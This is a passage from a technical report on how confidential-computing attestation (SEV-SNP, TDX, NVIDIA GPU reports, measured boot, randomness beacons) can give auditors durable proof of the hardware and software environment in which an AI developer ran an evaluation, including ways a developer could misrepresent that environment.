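AMD's optional identity block lets the owner of a virtual machine sign the expected MEASUREMENT and POLICY in advance. The firmware compares them with the actual values at launch and includes a hash of the owner's public key in its reports. This protects a cloud customer from a host that turns debugging on. It doesn't help an audit if the developer is the owner, because the developer would sign the policy it wanted. An auditor involved before the run could sign the block instead. A report containing the hash of the auditor's key would then show that the firmware had compared the actual values with those the auditor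 signed.

How much the other bits matter depends on what the audit has to protect. Some reduce leaks, such as the bits that turn off a power-measurement feature or hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which could otherwise look for patterns in it. These matter less if the developer already knows everything in the virtual machine, but they become important if the auditor has loaded confidential test questions that the developer must not see.

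ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE matters in both cases because the party under audit may own the building and so be able to attack the hardware physically. In one such attack, somebody modifies the memory so that two addresses lead to the same location, which can get around the hardware's tampering checks. Newer AMD firmware looks for such duplicates, and sets this bit if the check has finished and found none since the last reset.

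Version 5 of the report adds two fields, one listing the security mitigations active at launch and one listing those active when the report was generated. Asad and colleagues explain that a verifier can use these fields to tell a server that has applied a mitigation from one that merely runs newer firmware.

### Measured boot and the event log

Measured boot, in which each stage measures the next, uses the extend rule given earlier, R_new = H(R_old ‖ m).

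Real registers contain hundreds of bits, but a toy version can be worked out by hand. Let registers and measurements be two-digit numbers, let ‖ mean writing one number after the other, and let H(x) be the remainder after dividing x by 97. Suppose the boot loader has the measurement 12, the kernel has 45, and the initial ramdisk (a small set of files the kernel needs while starting) has 78. The register starts at 00.

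| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected components | H(0012) = 12 | H(1245) = 81 | H(8178) = 30 |
| Altered kernel, with measurement 46 | H(0012) = 12 | H(1246) = 82 | H(8278) = 33 |
| Kernel and ramdisk in reverse order | H(0012) = 12 | H(1278) = 17 | H(1745) = 96 |

The final value should be 30 only for the expected components in the expected order, but this toy hash is easy to cheat. The altered kernel could record 75 in step 3 instead of 78, and H(8275) is also 30. A real hash function such as SHA-384 prevents this.

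An auditor who has only the number 30 can't work out what the machine loaded. They also need the event log, which lists the measurements in order with a description of each. The auditor starts from zero, applies the extend rule to each entry, and compares the result with the register in the signed quote. If they match, the measurements in the log are the ones that went into the register. The auditor can then look up each measurement, for instance to find which kernel has the measurement 45.

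The log doesn't need a signature, because altering, removing or reordering a measurement would change the final value. But a match confirms only the hashes, not the descriptions beside them, which may be mistaken or deliberately false. An entry labeled "kernel 6.8" could contain the hash of something else.

The quote contains the registers but not the log. The log is ordinary data inside the virtual machine and disappears with it unless the developer saves a copy. Without the log, an auditor would have to guess the measurements and their order. Boot logs contain many entries, and some depend on the machine's configuration. With thirty entries and ten plausible values for each, there would be 10^30 combinations to try.

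AMD's firmware computes MEASUREMENT with a more elaborate version of the extend rule. The host loads the virtual machine's starting contents in 4 KB pages. For each page, the firmware hashes a 112-byte record that contains the old value, a hash of the page's contents, the page's type and address, and its access permissions. Moving a page to another address therefore changes the result, even if its contents stay the same.

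SEV-SNP's reports don't come with an event log for this process. To check MEASUREMENT, an auditor has to repeat the calculation from the original image files and launch settings, so the developer has to save those. Even small settings can change the value. For example, every virtual CPU adds a page with its starting state, so the same image gives different values with 16 and 32 virtual CPUs.

### Launch-time and runtime measurement

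MRTD and MEASUREMENT don't change after the virtual machine starts. TDX also has four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which software inside the virtual machine can extend but not return to an earlier value. According to *Proof of Cloud*, the usual division is that MRTD covers the virtual machine's firmware, RTMR0 covers that firmware's configuration, RTMR1 covers the kernel, initial ramdisk and boot parameters, RTMR2 covers applications, and RTMR3 is reserved.

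On the example server, the developer could have a launcher program record measurements of the benchmark script and the model's weights in the later registers before starting the test. The quote would then contain evidence about those files, which a launch measurement usually leaves out.

That evidence is reliable only if the launcher records the hash of the file it actually loads. A launcher could record the hash of one file and load another, and the register would hold the same value as if it had loaded the first. So the auditor has to work forwards from MRTD, checking that the virtual firmware is a version that accurately measures the kernel, that the kernel is part of a system that accurately measures the launcher, and so on. If the auditor can't identify one of these components, they have no reason to believe the measurements that it or any later component recorded.

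A quote generated before the launcher runs contains no information about the benchmark or the weights, and one generated before the evaluation ends doesn't cover anything loaded after the quote.

SEV-SNP's own report covers only the launch. According to Asad and colleagues, a typical launch measurement covers the virtual firmware, the kernel, the initial ramdisk, the kernel command line and the starting state of the virtual CPUs. It leaves out file systems that the virtual machine mounts from a disk, code that it downloads and any changes made while the machine runs. Model weights are usually too large for the initial ramdisk, so the measurement would normally leave them out too.

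A developer can indirectly include files that exist before the launch, including weights, in the launch measurement. Linux can check a read-only disk, block by block, against a single hash, and the developer can put that hash on the kernel's command line. MEASUREMENT then covers the hash, and a kernel that enforces the check will reject any block that doesn't match. The method doesn't cover anything the virtual machine creates or receives later.

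For everything else, SEV-SNP needs a virtual TPM (Trusted Platform Module), an emulated security chip with extendable registers like TDX's. *Proof of Cloud* warns that a virtual TPM normally depends on the hypervisor, so the developer or its cloud provider could write any values to the registers.

The solution is to run the virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine, where the hypervisor can't reach it, but out of reach of the operating system as well. Asad and colleagues describe a small program called a secure VM service module, which runs at privilege level 0 while the operating system runs at level 2. The service module can put a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in the report data of a level 0 report. The operating system can't obtain such a report itself, because the service module erases the level 0 communication key after it starts. An auditor would check the evidence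 in this order:

1. AMD's signature shows that a genuine chip made the report.
2. MEASUREMENT identifies the service module.
3. The level 0 in the VMPL field shows that the service module requested the report, and the report data identifies the virtual TPM's key.
4. The virtual TPM's signature covers its registers, and the event log explains their contents.

The developer has to save two signed statements, the virtual TPM's key, and an event log. The developer must also use a service module that the auditor can identify. Some cloud providers put their own software layer at this level, and *Proof of Cloud* notes that it isn't always open source. Microsoft Azure's layer was closed source until the company released OpenHCL. An outside auditor who finds the hash of a closed program at step 2 has to trust the provider's account of what the program does with the registers.

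### What no field covers

Neither report measures the hypervisor, the host's operating system or the operator's management software. MRSEAM covers only the TDX module, which sits between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machines. A cloud customer can accept this because the design treats the host's software as hostile. It may not be enough for an auditor, because each report describes only one virtual machine. A developer could provide a valid report on a safety evaluation while a second virtual machine on the same server did undeclared work. One of the designs in *Proof of Cloud* also measures the hypervisor, but it uses a separate TPM.

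The host can also influence the virtual machine in a way that MEASUREMENT doesn't show, because it supplies the page that lists the processor features available to the virtual machine. Asad and colleagues say in one passage that this page's contents are measured and in another that they aren't. AMD's specification supports the second description, since its formula includes the page's address and type but replaces the contents with zeros. The firmware corrects values that fail its security checks, but more than one value may pass. A host might therefore be able to hide a feature and make a numerical library use a different method, which could slightly change a model's outputs. This is unlikely to change the result of an audit, but it could explain small differences between the outputs of two runs with identical measurements.

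Measurements describe components at the moment they load. If an attacker exploits a kernel bug an hour later and rewrites the evaluation program in memory, the launch measurement stays the same. The runtime registers also stay the same unless some program records the change, which an attacker who controls the kernel can prevent. The hardware protects the virtual machine's memory from the host, but not from other software inside the same virtual machine. This limitation matters most for long runs, and for virtual machines that accept network connections or let the developer's staff log in.

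The reports don't show the server's location or the date, so an auditor needs other evidence for both. On the example server, none of the standard fields identifies the eight GPUs. Newer AMD reports include a bit that can show that the server has enabled trusted connections to devices, but the bit doesn't show which devices are attached or what firmware they run.

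## What a GPU's report contains and how it is tied to the CPU's

Since a TDX quote doesn't identify the example server's GPUs, each GPU must produce its own report. A GPU's report covers less than a CPU's. It also has no field identifying the CPU, so an auditor with nine valid reports still needs evidence that the nine chips worked together.

### How a GPU produces a report

On the example server, a program inside the confidential virtual machine requests the reports. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's question on NVIDIA's forum, sets out the path of a request:

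1. The program generates a nonce, or uses one that it received from outside.
2. It passes the nonce to an NVIDIA management library, which forwards it to the GPU driver, the software that the operating system uses to control the GPU.
3. The driver asks a control processor on the GPU for signed measurements. It uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets devices identify themselves and report their firmware.
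4. The GPU signs a report that includes the nonce, and the program requests the GPU's certificates separately.

Gu and colleagues describe the contents of the H100's report:

| Part of the report | Contents | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement records | 64 records, each with a type, a size and a hash | Whether the GPU's firmware and configuration match the reference values |
| Opaque data | Identifiers for the driver and VBIOS versions | Which reference values apply |
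| Nonce | The value that the program supplied | That the GPU signed the report after the nonce became known |
| Signature | Made with the GPU's attestation key | That the holder of that key made the report and nobody has altered it |

The VBIOS is firmware in a flash chip on the GPU's board. The driver package contains more firmware, which the driver loads onto the GPU at startup. NVIDIA publishes one file of reference values for each VBIOS version and another for each driver version. A match with these values shows that the GPU is in a state NVIDIA approved. However, the files label each record only with a number, so an outsider can't tell which piece of firmware a given hash belongs to.

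After checking a report, NVIDIA's software produces a list of claims, such as the hardware model, an identifier for the individual GPU, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. According to NVIDIA, the software also compares a firmware identifier in the GPU's attestation certificate with the report. This should expose a certificate that the GPU issued while it was running different firmware.

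A request to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*, an online checking service, contains a single 32-byte nonce and a list of reports with their certificates. A program can therefore give the same nonce to all eight GPUs and have their reports checked together. In a sample result from Intel (2026), the two GPUs have the same nonce, model and firmware versions but different device identifiers, as an auditor should expect.

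Intel also provides sample policies for judging such results. They require every GPU in the list to pass but don't specify how many GPUs it must contain, so a developer could satisfy them by submitting a passing report for one GPU and leaving out the other seven. The auditor therefore also has to check that there are eight reports and that they come from different devices.

A GPU that hasn't been tampered with can fail the comparison if it has been repaired and its driver is out of date. NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU, such as an H100 or H200, by programming fuses. NVIDIA warns that this repair changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers older than r550.127.05 don't account for the change. If one of the eight GPUs fails, the auditor should check the driver version and repair history before suspecting the developer.

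### What the GPU doesn't measure

A valid report includes a driver version but doesn't show that the driver is genuine. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of TDX with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, explains why. The GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads. The driver itself runs on the CPU, where the GPU can't measure it.

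If the developer modified the driver but not the firmware inside the package, the GPU's report would still contain the usual version number, and every measurement would match. The driver sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU, and CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with that setup. The auditor has to look for evidence about the driver on the CPU's side, such as the hash of a read-only disk in the launch measurements or a log from Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which measures files when programs open them.

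The GPU's records cover its own firmware and configuration, but not the AI model weights or programs that the virtual machine later sends to it.

### Whether the report shows confidential mode

Gu and colleagues explain that a memory chip attached to the GPU can store the confidential-mode setting, which takes effect at the next reset. In this mode, the GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected region, stops the host from reading it, and encrypts the data it exchanges with the confidential virtual machine.

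Gu and colleagues also measured how much the mode hides from the host. Their program read the whole 16 MB window through which a host normally controls an H100, in about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned non-zero values fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02% (1,042 locations) with it on. NVIDIA doesn't publish what these locations do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why they have to stay accessible.

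Confidential mode reduces speed, which gives developers a reason to leave it off. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, ran a small (8-billion-parameter) language model on one H200, with and without TDX and the GPU's confidential mode. With both protections on, throughput was 62.8% lower when the GPU handled one request at a time and 35.0% lower when it handled 64 at a time. Results from one GPU and a model of this size may not predict the slowdown on the example server.

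An auditor would therefore like the report to include the mode, but it isn't in NVIDIA's list of claims. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a server with eight GPUs, all in confidential mode, and has staff confirm the mode with a command-line tool. CENSUS's server program similarly checked that confidential computing was on, the GPU wasn't in a development mode, and the GPU was ready for work.

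Confidential mode may still affect one of the 64 records. Gu and colleagues say that the records cover configuration as well as firmware, and Schambach and colleagues say that a successful check shows the GPU is in confidential mode. If they are right, a GPU with the mode off should fail the comparison with the reference values. NVIDIA's list doesn't confirm this or identify the record.

A GPU can sign reports for the server's management system, for infrastructure checks, as well as for a confidential virtual machine. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose a common format for the results of combined CPU and GPU checks on Microsoft's cloud in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The format includes a "purpose" claim to stop someone from using a result of one kind where the other is required.

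For a stored proof, it is safest to assume that a valid GPU report doesn't prove the mode was on. The developer should run a measured program that reads each GPU's mode, blocks the evaluation if the mode is off on any GPU, and records the result in a runtime register. The evidence for the mode is then the TDX quote combined with the auditor's knowledge of that program.

The "ready" state has the same gap. After each restart, software in the virtual machine has to switch the GPU to this state before the GPU accepts work. The GPU is meant to be checked first, but that is up to the software. CENSUS observed that the GPU's report doesn't show the state, so an auditor can't tell from the report whether the virtual machine waited for the check to succeed or skipped it.

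### Several GPUs and the switches between them

A model too large for one GPU must run on several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In many eight-GPU servers, the links run through separate chips called NVSwitches. In the server Gu and colleagues used, each H100 connects to four NVSwitches.

Google Cloud's interface for NVIDIA evidence has three alternative formats, and a developer can fill in only one:

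- Single GPU passthrough gives a virtual machine one GPU. NVIDIA's template uses it on a server with eight GPUs, which presumably means eight virtual machines, each with its own CPU report.
- Protected PCIe gives one virtual machine several GPUs. Data between CPU and GPU travels encrypted over PCIe, the server's standard connection for add-on devices. Data between GPUs crosses NVLink unencrypted, because encryption would slow it down.
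- Multi-GPU secure passthrough is probably the Blackwell version, since NVIDIA planned to introduce NVLink encryption with that generation.

An auditor should find out which of these the developer used. Under Protected PCIe, a person who could tap or alter the traffic at an NVSwitch could read or change a model's intermediate results, and all eight GPUs would still produce valid reports. This matters when the developer controls the building. Gu and colleagues include this kind of interception in their threat model.

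The switches can provide evidence too. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists claims similar to a GPU's, including a switch's model, identifier, secure boot status and debug status. An optional claim identifies the GPUs connected to the switch, and NVIDIA's list of GPU claims has a matching optional claim for switches. With both, an auditor can check that the eight GPUs' claims match the switches' claims, which would expose a report from a GPU in another server. If the example server has four switches, a complete proof contains thirteen pieces of evidence instead of nine.

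Kostal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that GPUs never share confidential data over NVLink. That assumption is reasonable when eight GPUs run independent jobs, but it doesn't fit a single model spread across all eight, which is how developers train and test most large models. An auditor would need further evidence about the NVLink connections before applying their format to such a run.

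### What changes on Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Blackwell's results look almost the same as Hopper's. Intel's sample token has the usual claims for Blackwell GPUs with driver 590.48.01 and VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35. NVIDIA's description of its architecture check mentions only Ampere and Hopper, but the GPUs in Intel's sample pass the check, so the description is probably out of date.

The larger change is Trusted I/O, which would let a GPU read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory directly. Today neither chip can access the other's protected memory, so the sender encrypts the data and places it in a shared buffer, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it. With Trusted I/O, the hardware encrypts the PCIe link, and trusted firmware on the CPU's side (the TDX module on Intel machines) helps decide which devices get access.

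This would help audits because Intel's firmware would enforce part of the link between CPU and GPU, so the auditor could rely less on the driver. It isn't finished, and Gu and colleagues found from the notes for driver 590 that Hopper and Blackwell both still use the shared buffer. Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in version 6.19, in February 2026.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers SPDM attestation for several network chips and for the NVLink 6 switch chip, which is part of Vera Rubin, the platform after Blackwell. Its list of devices contains no GPU, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a Rubin GPU's report has the same 64 records as an H100's.

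According to the same documentation, small security chips on some NVIDIA systems measure the NVSwitches, the server's management controller and the CPU's startup firmware, and the management controller collects the results. These board-level measurements could cover host firmware that a TDX quote leaves out. But they reach the auditor through the operator's management system, and NVIDIA leaves instance-specific values out of the reference data, so the auditor would need another way to show that the measurements came from the example server.

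### How well the encrypted connection protects the run

Even genuine reports describe a useful environment only if data stays protected as it moves between the CPU and the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested this on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s. Their setup didn't support confidential computing across several GPUs, so they gave one GPU to one virtual machine. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record their activity and inspected the shared buffers from the host, where an attacker would be.

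They identified six routes for data, which use different keys, and counted 44 keys that the driver and the GPU derive from one shared secret at startup. CENSUS examined the driver separately and also found 44 keys in use, out of 112 available slots. The matching counts are some evidence that both groups understood the design correctly.

None of the weaknesses they list would let someone forge a report. The weaknesses concern the information that surrounds the encrypted data:

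- Commands from the driver to the GPU's control processor are encrypted, but their headers aren't. An attacker on the host could change the position markers in the queue and so reorder, repeat or drop commands.
- The time that a memory transfer takes can reveal its size. The effect was small up to 256 bytes and clear at 4,096 bytes.
- When the GPU erases memory, its completion signal travels unprotected, so the host could tamper with it.

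These weaknesses matter more for secrecy than for a developer's claim about a test result. An attacker who drops a command is more likely to crash the run than to produce a convincing false score, though Gu and colleagues count the first weakness as a partial loss of integrity.

Protection is less certain on the route that carries model weights, training data and GPU programs, the data most important to an AI audit. NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software handles this route. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the right encryption keys and call encryption functions, but they could not follow the data any further, and they label their description of the route as speculation. Their evidence suggests that the data is properly encrypted, but outsiders have not confirmed this.

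### Why valid reports may come from unrelated machines

Suppose the developer owns three servers. On server A, an approved virtual machine runs on a genuine Intel processor and produces a valid TDX quote. Server B has eight genuine GPUs in confidential mode, which produce eight valid reports. The developer runs the actual evaluation on server C, which has no protection, and edits the results. The developer then gives the auditor the quote from A and the reports from B, whose signatures are all valid and whose measurements all match.

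A shared nonce doesn't prevent this. It shows that all nine chips signed after the nonce became known, but the developer also knows the nonce and can send it to any chip it owns. A GPU responds to any request and can't verify whether the request came from a confidential virtual machine.

Existing services that check CPU and GPU evidence together don't necessarily show that the chips worked together. Intel's service accepts a TDX quote and up to eight GPU reports in one request and returns a single signed result. According to Intel, its client collects the CPU and GPU evidence independently, and the GPU may be in the same server or a remote one. Intel's description doesn't mention putting a hash of the GPU reports into the quote. The signature shows that Intel's service checked both kinds of evidence.

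Kostal and colleagues provide an optional claim for whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". Its definition doesn't say what proof is enough, so an auditor who finds "true" should still ask how the verifier reached that value.

CENSUS built its own link because Intel's combined check wasn't working on Google Cloud when it ran its tests. Its server program created a key and a certificate inside the confidential virtual machine, then put the client's nonce and a hash of the certificate into the quote's report data. The client checked the quote, opened an encrypted web connection to the server, and confirmed that the server used the certificate whose hash was in the quote. The server then checked its GPU and sent the result over this connection.

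This works well for a customer who is online at the time, because only the attested virtual machine could have answered on that connection, but it works poorly for a stored proof. Both ends of an encrypted web connection share the same session keys, so a customer could have invented the contents of a recorded session, and the recording would not convince anyone else. The quote in CENSUS's design covers the certificate but not the GPU's report. The server also chose the GPU's nonce, so even the live customer relied on the server program to request a new report instead of reusing an old one.

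### Putting eight GPU reports into one quote

For a stored proof, the remedy is to put a hash of the GPU reports in the CPU's quote. In the following illustration, which is not a published standard, n is the 32-byte nonce, G1 to G8 are the GPU reports, and H is a hash function.

1. The virtual machine gives n to all eight GPUs and receives G1 to G8.
2. It hashes each report. With SHA-384, each hash is 48 bytes long.
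3. It joins n and the eight hashes in a fixed order, which gives 32 + 8 × 48 = 416 bytes.
4. It hashes these 416 bytes with SHA-512. The result is 64 bytes long and exactly fills the report data field.
5. It requests a TDX quote with this value and saves the quote, n, the eight reports and their certificates.

In short, leaving aside the two hash lengths:

report data = H(n, H(G1), H(G2), …, H(G8))

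A year later, the auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 with the saved files and compares the result with the quote. If the developer had replaced even one report, the values would differ.

The report data field has room for only one such value. To include the test results or a server's certificate as well, the developer should add their hashes to the list before the final step. Hashing each report separately also lets the developer publish the eight hashes without identifying individual GPUs.

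The hash catches some kinds of cheating and misses others:

| What the developer does | Does the hash reveal it? | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces G5 after the quote exists | Yes | |
| Deletes G8 from the archive | Yes | |
| Has one GPU produce all eight reports | No | The same device certificate appears eight times |
| Collects reports from GPUs that the virtual machine never uses | No | Knowledge of the software in the virtual machine |
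| Runs the evaluation on another server | No | Knowledge of that software, and a link from the results to the quote |

A matching hash shows that software in the virtual machine had this exact set of reports, or at least their hashes, when it requested the quote, but not how the software got them. A program on a server with no GPU attached could receive eight GPU reports over the network, hash them and request a quote.

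### What the software in the virtual machine has to do

To conclude that the virtual machine used these eight GPUs, the auditor needs to know that its software would not have worked with any others. The TDX measurements have to lead to a program that does the following on each GPU before the evaluation starts:

- opens an encrypted session and confirms that the GPU at the other end is the one that signed the report
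- reads the mode and stops if it isn't confidential
- sends model weights and test data only through such sessions.

The auditor can repeat many of the other checks later, because the signatures, certificates and measurements are in the saved files. The auditor can't recheck the session, because its keys disappear when the run ends. That step relies on the program, so the developer must not be able to change the driver. A modified driver could report a session with one GPU while sending the work to another.

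The session check also deals with a host that forwards the driver's messages to a GPU in a different building. The host can pass on the encrypted messages but can't read or answer them. If the evaluation runs, the distant GPU is doing the work, so the claim about the chips is still true and only a claim about their location would be false.

*ENCLAVEX* comes close to this arrangement. Schambach and colleagues add a module to the Linux kernel in the virtual machine, and the startup measurements cover that module. The module has the driver attest the GPU, then sends the CPU and GPU reports to a separate service. If the service accepts the reports, it gives the module a signing key. The module then measures the AI program and signs the result, and the service releases the decryption keys for the model and data only if it accepts that measurement too. For an audit, the developer would have to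 store the same evidence, because a later auditor can't observe the service's decision.

How far an auditor can identify the software depends partly on the cloud provider. CENSUS built a virtual machine from a public Ubuntu image, with the kernel, the initial ramdisk and the boot parameters in one file. It calculated the expected value of RTMR1 in advance, and the actual value matched exactly. With a Google tool, it could also reproduce MRTD, which covers the virtual machine's firmware. But Google hadn't published the firmware's source code, so the auditor has to trust Google that the firmware measured the kernel correctly.

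The GPUs could also change during the run. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the host can detach a GPU, reattach it or give it to another virtual machine. Kostal and colleagues require the operator to block such changes and warn that a combined result describes the machine only at the moment the evidence was collected.

A replacement GPU wouldn't have the old session keys, so the driver would have to open a new session before using it. The program can then stop or record the new GPU in a runtime register. Either would leave evidence for the auditor if the developer requests a second set of GPU reports and a second quote at the end. Matching identifiers in the two sets of reports show that the same eight GPUs were present at both times. To check whether those GPUs also did the work in between, the auditor has to read the program's code for handling a lost session.

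## Replacing the live challenge with public randomness and timestamps

The hash that ties the example server's eight GPU reports to its quote includes a nonce, n. In a live check, the verifier would have sent n and checked that it came back signed. The verifier also knows when it sent n, so it can limit the age of the reply. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues write this check as

time(RG) − time(NS) < threshold

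where NS is the sending of the nonce and RG is the moment when the verifier reaches its result. Both times come from the verifier's clock, so nobody has to trust a clock on the prover's machine.

A year later, the auditor can read n in the files, but the number doesn't show when it was generated, and the auditor has no record of their own to check. If the developer chose n, it could have picked the number in January, had the chips sign it that day, and later claimed that both happened on 3 March.

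A nonce from a third party the auditor doesn't know is hardly better. Suppose a consultancy hired by the developer claims to have sent the nonce on 3 March. It could have sent it weeks earlier, or later claimed as its own a nonce that the developer supplied. If the consultancy is honest, its word establishes the date, but then the auditor is relying on that word, and the chip's signature adds no evidence about time.

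### What "non-interactive" and "persistent" mean

A proof is non-interactive if the prover can produce it and a verifier can check it without the verifier sending the prover anything. Both may use public values. In *Confidential Computing Proofs* (ACM Queue, 2024), Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues also want their proofs to be universally verifiable, meaning that any party who knows the claim can check the proof.

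The attestation literature has used "non-interactive" in a weaker sense. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, applies the term to protocols in which the prover sends reports at intervals without waiting for a challenge. An online verifier can record when each report arrives, but an auditor who starts a year later can't.

A proof is persistent if a saved copy contains everything needed to repeat the check at any later date and get the same answer under the same policy. The exceptions are a few public keys, such as the vendor's root key, which the auditor has to get independently of the prover.

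A proof can have one of these properties without the other. A quote whose certificates exist only on the vendor's server may be non-interactive, but nobody can check it after the vendor shuts down the server. A complete archive of a live exchange lasts as long as its files, but only the verifier who sent the nonce knows that the nonce was fresh.

A signature doesn't show when it was made, because it verifies the same way whether the chip signed yesterday or two years ago. At best, the key gives a loose earliest date, since a key that depends on firmware version 7 can't have signed anything before that version existed. The software in the virtual machine could write the time into the report data, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that many TEEs can only read a clock outside the TEE. On a rented or owned server, the host controls that clock.

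A signature also can't show how long a state lasted, because the chip signs at one moment. The signature would still be valid if the developer had shut down the virtual machine a second later.

### Attestation as a proof system

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft compare attestation reports with the proofs that cryptographers study. They start with a property, written as a function that returns true or false. The function's public inputs define the claim, and its private inputs, called witnesses, are what the prover wants to keep secret. In one example, the public inputs are the hash of a database, a query and the answer, and the witness is the database itself. The function returns true if the database has that hash and running the query on it gives that answer.

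To prove the claim, the prover starts a TEE with a program both sides have agreed on. The program reads the public inputs from its initial memory, gets the witness from the host, and evaluates the function. It requests an attestation report only if the function returns true. A report commits to the program's code, its initial configuration, and a message the program chooses while running. This report contains no information about the witness, because the hardware measured the memory before the witness arrived.

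Whoever checks the proof has to confirm that the report comes from a trusted hardware platform, that the code measurement belongs to a program that correctly implements the property, and that the memory measurement matches the claim.

Cryptographers call a proof system sound if nobody can produce a valid proof without a valid witness. The soundness of the hardware version depends on the chip's design, manufacture, supply chain and operation. If a cosmic ray flips a bit undetected, the TEE may sign a false result, whereas a mathematical proof with the same error would fail to verify. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that verifiers could reduce such risks by accepting only processors in a trusted data centre, but this does little for an auditor when the developer owns the data centre.

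The mathematical alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation had a certain result without revealing its private inputs. The comparison by Russinovich and colleagues comes out roughly like this:

| | Hardware proof | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What soundness depends on | The hardware, the vendor's certificates, the code in the TEE | Mathematical assumptions, the compiler, sometimes a trusted setup |
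| Cost for the prover | Under 10% extra on recent TEEs | Several orders of magnitude more than the computation itself |
| Size and checking time | Intel SGX: about 2,355 bytes, 27 ms; AMD SEV-SNP: about 640 bytes, 13 ms | Simplest kind: 64 bytes, under 1 ms; Nova, for large computations: about 9 KB, 100 ms |
| Who can see the private inputs | Nobody outside the TEE | The prover |
| Changing to algorithms that resist quantum computers | Many parties have to coordinate, possibly with new hardware | A software update, but to less efficient and less mature methods |

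The first overhead figure is for CPUs. Schambach and colleagues measured much larger losses on an H200 GPU. Microsoft sells TEE-based cloud services, so its staff have a reason to favor the hardware column, though they concede that "evidence" may be a more accurate word than "proof".

A zero-knowledge proof about a computation holds whichever machine did the work, so it can't replace hardware attestation in showing that the machine was a genuine Intel server in a particular state. But it could hide part of the hardware evidence. A developer could prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid report from some certified chip without revealing which one, which would keep competitors from counting its machines. This would take a lot of computation. Russinovich and colleagues cite a proof that someone holds a valid chain of web certificates, which took 3 million equations and would need one to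 two minutes on more recent systems.

In their main example, Alice wants to rent Bob's sailboat and prove that she meets his conditions without showing him her documents. Her proof includes the date and an identifier for her connection to Bob, so that Bob can't reuse it to rent a boat from a competitor. Anyone can check the stored proof, but it doesn't show them that the connection was live at the time, which only Alice and Bob know.

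### Gen, Prove and Verify

Drean, Jepsen and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, give a compact formal version. Their system, Argos, is for fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data that it can't decrypt. The client needs to know that the server ran the right program, so the server signs a transcript of the work. The scheme consists of three algorithms:

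Gen(1^λ) → (pk, sk)

Prove_sk(x, g) → (y, π), where y = g(x)

Verify_pk(y, x, π) → true or false

Gen creates a public key pk and a private key sk, and λ sets the level of security. The client's input is x, the program is g, and the output is y. The signed transcript π contains hashes of the program, its starting state, and all its inputs and outputs. The scheme is complete if Verify accepts every honest result, and sound if an adversary can't make Verify accept a y that differs from g(x).

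The argument for soundness assumes that an attacker can't extract sk from the security chip and that the startup hardware loaded the right security monitor, a program of about 18,000 lines that isolates the other programs. It also assumes that the monitor has no bugs, that the isolation keeps the attacker from changing the program or its data, and that the processor calculates correctly. Under these assumptions, the attacker can only cheat by forging the chip's signature. Like Asad and colleagues, Drean and colleagues treat physical attacks as out of scope.

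Ordinary attestation begins with a challenge because the client wants to trust the TEE before sending it secrets. Argos doesn't need this step because the data stays encrypted. The server signs once at the end, which takes the security chip about 196 milliseconds. The client's encrypted input also serves as a nonce, because secure encryption uses new random numbers each time. Nobody could have made a transcript containing that input before the client encrypted it, but only the client knows when that was.

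None of the three algorithms has a time among its inputs. For a stored proof of environment, Verify needs two, an earliest time a and a latest time b. If e is the claimed environment, then

Verify(e, a, b, π) → true or false

should return true only if genuine chips in state e signed between a and b.

### The earliest time

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals, an idea that goes back to the computer scientist Michael Rabin. *An authentication protocol based on chaos and zero knowledge proof* (2020) lists four requirements for the numbers: nobody can predict them, they are close to uniformly random, anyone can read them, and anyone can verify that nobody knew them before publication.

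The US standards agency NIST runs a public randomness beacon. *OConsent* (2022) shows a sample record, number 1,084,642 in the series, timestamped 15:25:00 UTC on 28 September 2020. The record lists the interval between values as 60,000 milliseconds, or one minute.

The developer can make its nonce from such a value:

n = H(v ‖ label)

Here v is the beacon's value, and the label names the server and the run, so that two servers get different nonces in the same minute. If nobody knew v before it was published, all nine chips signed after its publication, because the GPU reports and the quote all depend on n. The developer saves the beacon's signed record with the proof, and the auditor checks the record's signature with the beacon's public key.

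The weak point is the condition that nobody knew v before its release. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) points out that whoever owns a simple beacon, or breaks into it, can predict or influence its future values. A developer who got v a week early could have made the reports at any time during that week.

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on a single beacon can hash values from several together. If two beacons publish in the same minute, the developer has to know both values in advance to cheat. For an auditor who distrusts the chip vendor's government, adding a second beacon works better than adding a second chip vendor, because the auditor's own government can run one of the beacons. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) proposes a beacon in which several verifiers jointly generate and certify the random numbers, but leaves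 its formal analysis to future research.

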